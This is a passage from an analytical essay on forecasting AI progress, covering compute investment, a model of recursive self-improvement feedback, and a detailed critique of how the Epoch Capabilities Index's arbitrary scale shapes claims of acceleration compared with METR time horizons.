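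Keeping up growth of 4x a year would be far more expensive. Investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and expects investors to commit such sums in steps, waiting to see what each one earns. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems has grown 3.55x a year since GPT-4.

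Progress should continue after that point, because even with flat investment, companies would add new chips every year and the chips would keep improving. The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

### When AI does the research

In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, only experimental compute improves algorithms, so a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. The authors acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, disputes the assumption and concludes there is a good chance that limited compute would not prevent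 such acceleration.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how strong the feedback is. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their model, it does if

r·e·k > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The number k measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, rises as algorithms improve. They estimate k at 6.5 from the relation between scores and training compute. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. With these values of r and k, the condition becomes e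 > 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would have to double research productivity roughly every four months.

The evidence on e is weak. In a survey for a 2026 Anthropic model, the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit from AI was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give 4.4% per point.

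They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that figure instead of threefold raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. Their conclusion therefore holds only if the engineers overstated their gains or the slower estimate is right.

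An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point now adds more to research than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

Feedback below the threshold speeds up progress, but progress still depends on compute. If the three numbers stay constant, AI's contribution multiplies the effect of growth in staff and compute, and halving the growth of both would still eventually halve the rate of algorithmic progress. Above the threshold, algorithmic progress no longer follows growth in staff and compute in this way, and a forecast based on compute would underestimate how fast progress will be.

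Even then, acceleration might be brief or narrow. If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the other parts soon limit overall progress. A program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency, for instance, can at most double its speed. AI also improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, which include most of METR's tasks. The trend on METR's chart could therefore accelerate while AI improves much more slowly at work that needs judgement.

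Whitfill co-wrote both papers, one of which assumes there is no feedback of the kind the other tries to measure. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

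## The Epoch Capabilities Index: acceleration on a scale without natural units

Cunningham and colleagues state their threshold for self-sustaining progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so their result depends on what a point represents. ECI points have no meaning outside the index, unlike the minutes on METR's chart.

Epoch AI built the index because individual benchmarks stop separating the best models once they saturate, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on a mock version of the AIME exam. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock exam and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. None of these tests can measure the full gap in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

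### How the index joins tests together

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the function METR uses to turn a number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a few extra points of capability take a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

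A program estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It does not use release dates or compute. Models scored on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, although the data behind these links are sparse. One edition used 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

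New results, or a new way of fitting them, can therefore change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which end in December 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1.

The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless. Adding 1,000 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 0 and 1, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would score 1.85 rather than 167, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra would be 85% rather than 11%.

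Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that a single value or slope is meaningless by itself. But it also calls the scale linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On this view, a change in the slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed.

### The April 2024 break

Epoch AI's best-known claim about the index is that the top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an 85% increase that Epoch AI rounds up in its headline.

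Two lines with a movable break always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the broken line. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, AIC favoured it in about 90% of the samples and BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

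The slope before the break is the weaker half of the comparison. Only six of the 17 records fall in that period, and they do not lie along a steady line:

| Record holder | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |

From Gopher to GPT-4, the best score rose by about 17 points a year, faster than the slope after the break. From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, it rose by less than one point a year. The slope of 8.3 before the break therefore averages a period of fast growth and a period of almost none. The early scores are also very uncertain, and Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out pre-2023 models does not change its conclusions much. But the data before the break then mainly cover the period of almost no growth, and almost any later growth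 would look fast by comparison.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. It also started nearly five points above the other line, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' pace. Part of the acceleration in the first analysis is therefore a one-time jump, and the rest is a faster rate of improvement that has lasted.

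### No further acceleration since GPT-5

Naam reads the evidence as showing that the rate of progress has not kept climbing, and the index scores so far support this. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose at 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it rose at 14.9 points a year. Extending the comparison to Astra, which scored 167, gives about 16.

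These rates are too noisy to rule out a moderate change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which would put the rate since GPT-5 between 11 and 19 points a year. Still, the public scores contain no evidence that the 2024 acceleration was the first of several.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled seems to contradict Naam. METR's evidence included a benchmark trend, but that trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index, according to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment. METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published, mainly because METR included newer models that the company had not released. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private, with few results connecting them to the public data. Progress inside one company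 could have sped up before the public index shows it, but outsiders cannot yet check whether it has.

### Equal steps of what?

All these comparisons assume that a one-point gain near 155 represents as much progress as a one-point gain near 125. We can learn about AI from a slope, or a change in slope, only if equal steps on the axis correspond to equal changes in something real.

An ordinary percentage score shows why this is a strong assumption. Suppose the same trick solves 60 of a test's 100 problems. A model that learns the trick gains 60 points, and the chart shows a leap. If the designer had included only 10 such problems, the same model would have gained 10 points. Both versions of the test rank the new model above the old one, but the measured improvement is six times as large on the first version.

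The same freedom can remove the April 2024 break. The two fitted lines meet at an ECI score of roughly 130, so one can leave scores up to 130 unchanged and count each point above 130 as 0.54 of a point (8.3 divided by 15.5).

| Model | ECI | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 140.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 147.5 |

Every model keeps its rank, but the fitted trend now rises at a constant 8.3 points a year. A different rescaling could make the same data show a slowdown.

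Epoch AI has a partial answer, because this rescaling breaks the formula. A benchmark that spans the 130 mark would no longer follow a logistic curve, since its scores would rise almost twice as fast per point above the mark as below it. If logistic curves really describe the benchmarks, only the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and the bend is real on that scale. But the formula requires all benchmark curves to have the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. The logistic shape is a convention, and other S-shaped curves may fit about as well while spacing the models differently.

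Even if the formula is exactly right, it measures something narrower than capability. It can be written in terms of odds:

score/(1 − score) = e^(α·(C − D))

Each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. For a slope of 0.21, that is a factor of about 1.23. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond to equal ratios of odds on test questions, but not necessarily to equal gains in the ability to do research or run a business.

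The benchmarks in the index also change. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks for Epoch AI to track, seven of which feed into the index. Benchmark designers write tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, and they test skills that developers are working on. If new tests favour multi-step reasoning just as developers begin to train for it, reasoning models will score higher on the index both because they are better and because more of the questions test what they do well.

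A single number also hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits this kind of data with four abilities instead of one and adds scores for groups of people. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If progress on fluid intelligence follows a linear trend, models would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. However, four of the ten fitting runs settled on a different solution, which shifts those dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

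### One step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Two credible charts of the same models can show very different shapes of progress. On ordinary axes, the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves upwards. A reader who sees only one of these charts might expect steady improvement or explosive growth, depending on which one it is.

METR's corrected time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks later. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability were proportional to minutes, one update would have added more capability than all earlier work on AI combined. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

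The table compares the step with the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Last step as a share of the earlier rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 4 | 293 | 719 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 | 0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 21% |
| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 21% |

When the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the two measures give almost exactly the same step size. One chart looks steady and the other explosive because of the axis.

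This does not make the logarithmic version the true one, because minutes have a real zero and doubling them is meaningful. If AI could take over all tasks up to a given length, an employer who pays by the hour would have good reason to care about minutes. But the time a person needs may grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task. A multiplication that takes an adult a second might take a child a minute, and few people would conclude that the adult is 60 times better at mathematics. If this holds in general, steady gains in AI ability would make the time horizon grow exponentially, without any acceleration in ability.

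### Scores that stop at 100%

Percentage scores have the opposite problem, because they have to level off even if ability keeps growing. o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, so no later model could beat it by more than 22.7 points. If some of the official answers are wrong, a chart of GPQA scores will flatten below 100%.

Epoch AI's formula shows how misleading the flattening can be. The next table uses its slopes for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. Each row is ten capability points above the last, which is about eight and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

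| Capability (ECI) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 95% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

On ARC-AGI, the gains are 21, 47, 23 and 4 points. A reader of that column would see progress speed up and then nearly stop, although capability grew at the same rate throughout. On WeirdML, the gains stay between 12 and 20 points. The S-curve on ARC-AGI is a property of the test, so its inflection point isn't evidence that AI is approaching a limit.

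Converting percentages to odds removes the ceiling in theory. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of success, from 49:1 to 99:1, but on a test of 200 questions that doubling depends on two answers. Epoch AI's rule for including a model reflects this weakness by requiring at least four of the model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for differences between tests. As models improve, the index needs a constant supply of harder benchmarks, so its contents keep changing.

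### What the index can still predict

The units matter much less to someone who wants to predict a particular result. If models have usually begun to pass some practical test at about the same ECI score, a forecaster can estimate when the best model will reach that score. Changing the scale would move the trend and the threshold together, so the predicted date would not change as long as the forecaster transformed the whole curve rather than drawing a new straight line on the new axis. The best scale for this purpose is the one on which past extrapolations have worked.

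The index has some predictive value. When Epoch AI launched it, they noted that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon should double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The conversion is only approximate, since Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than Opus 4.5 but its time horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. The index is worse at predicting scores on single tests. In one edition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was four points ahead of GPT-5 mini but scored 10% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini scored 19%.

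Astra's score is a test of the index's own trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicted 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, which is close to the line. But the forecast covered only three months, and the interval also included 162.5, a score that would have meant no progress since Claude Fable 5. A year of such forecasts would be a much better test.

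The other defence is that the acceleration also appears on other scales. An arbitrary stretch in one scale could produce a bend, but several separate scales are less likely to be stretched at the same point in time. Epoch AI's first analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024, six months after the break in the ECI. In Epoch AI's later comparison of eight curves, the ECI and a new index of mathematics results sped up along with METR's horizon. The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

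The three measures are not fully independent. FrontierMath and the mock AIME exam contribute to both of Epoch AI's indices. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would appear to speed up when models reached them. This is much the same distortion as adding reasoning tests to the ECI in 2024, so the bends could share a cause in how people build tests.

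A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in trend. The three measures that showed acceleration draw mainly on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that a computer cannot easily check.
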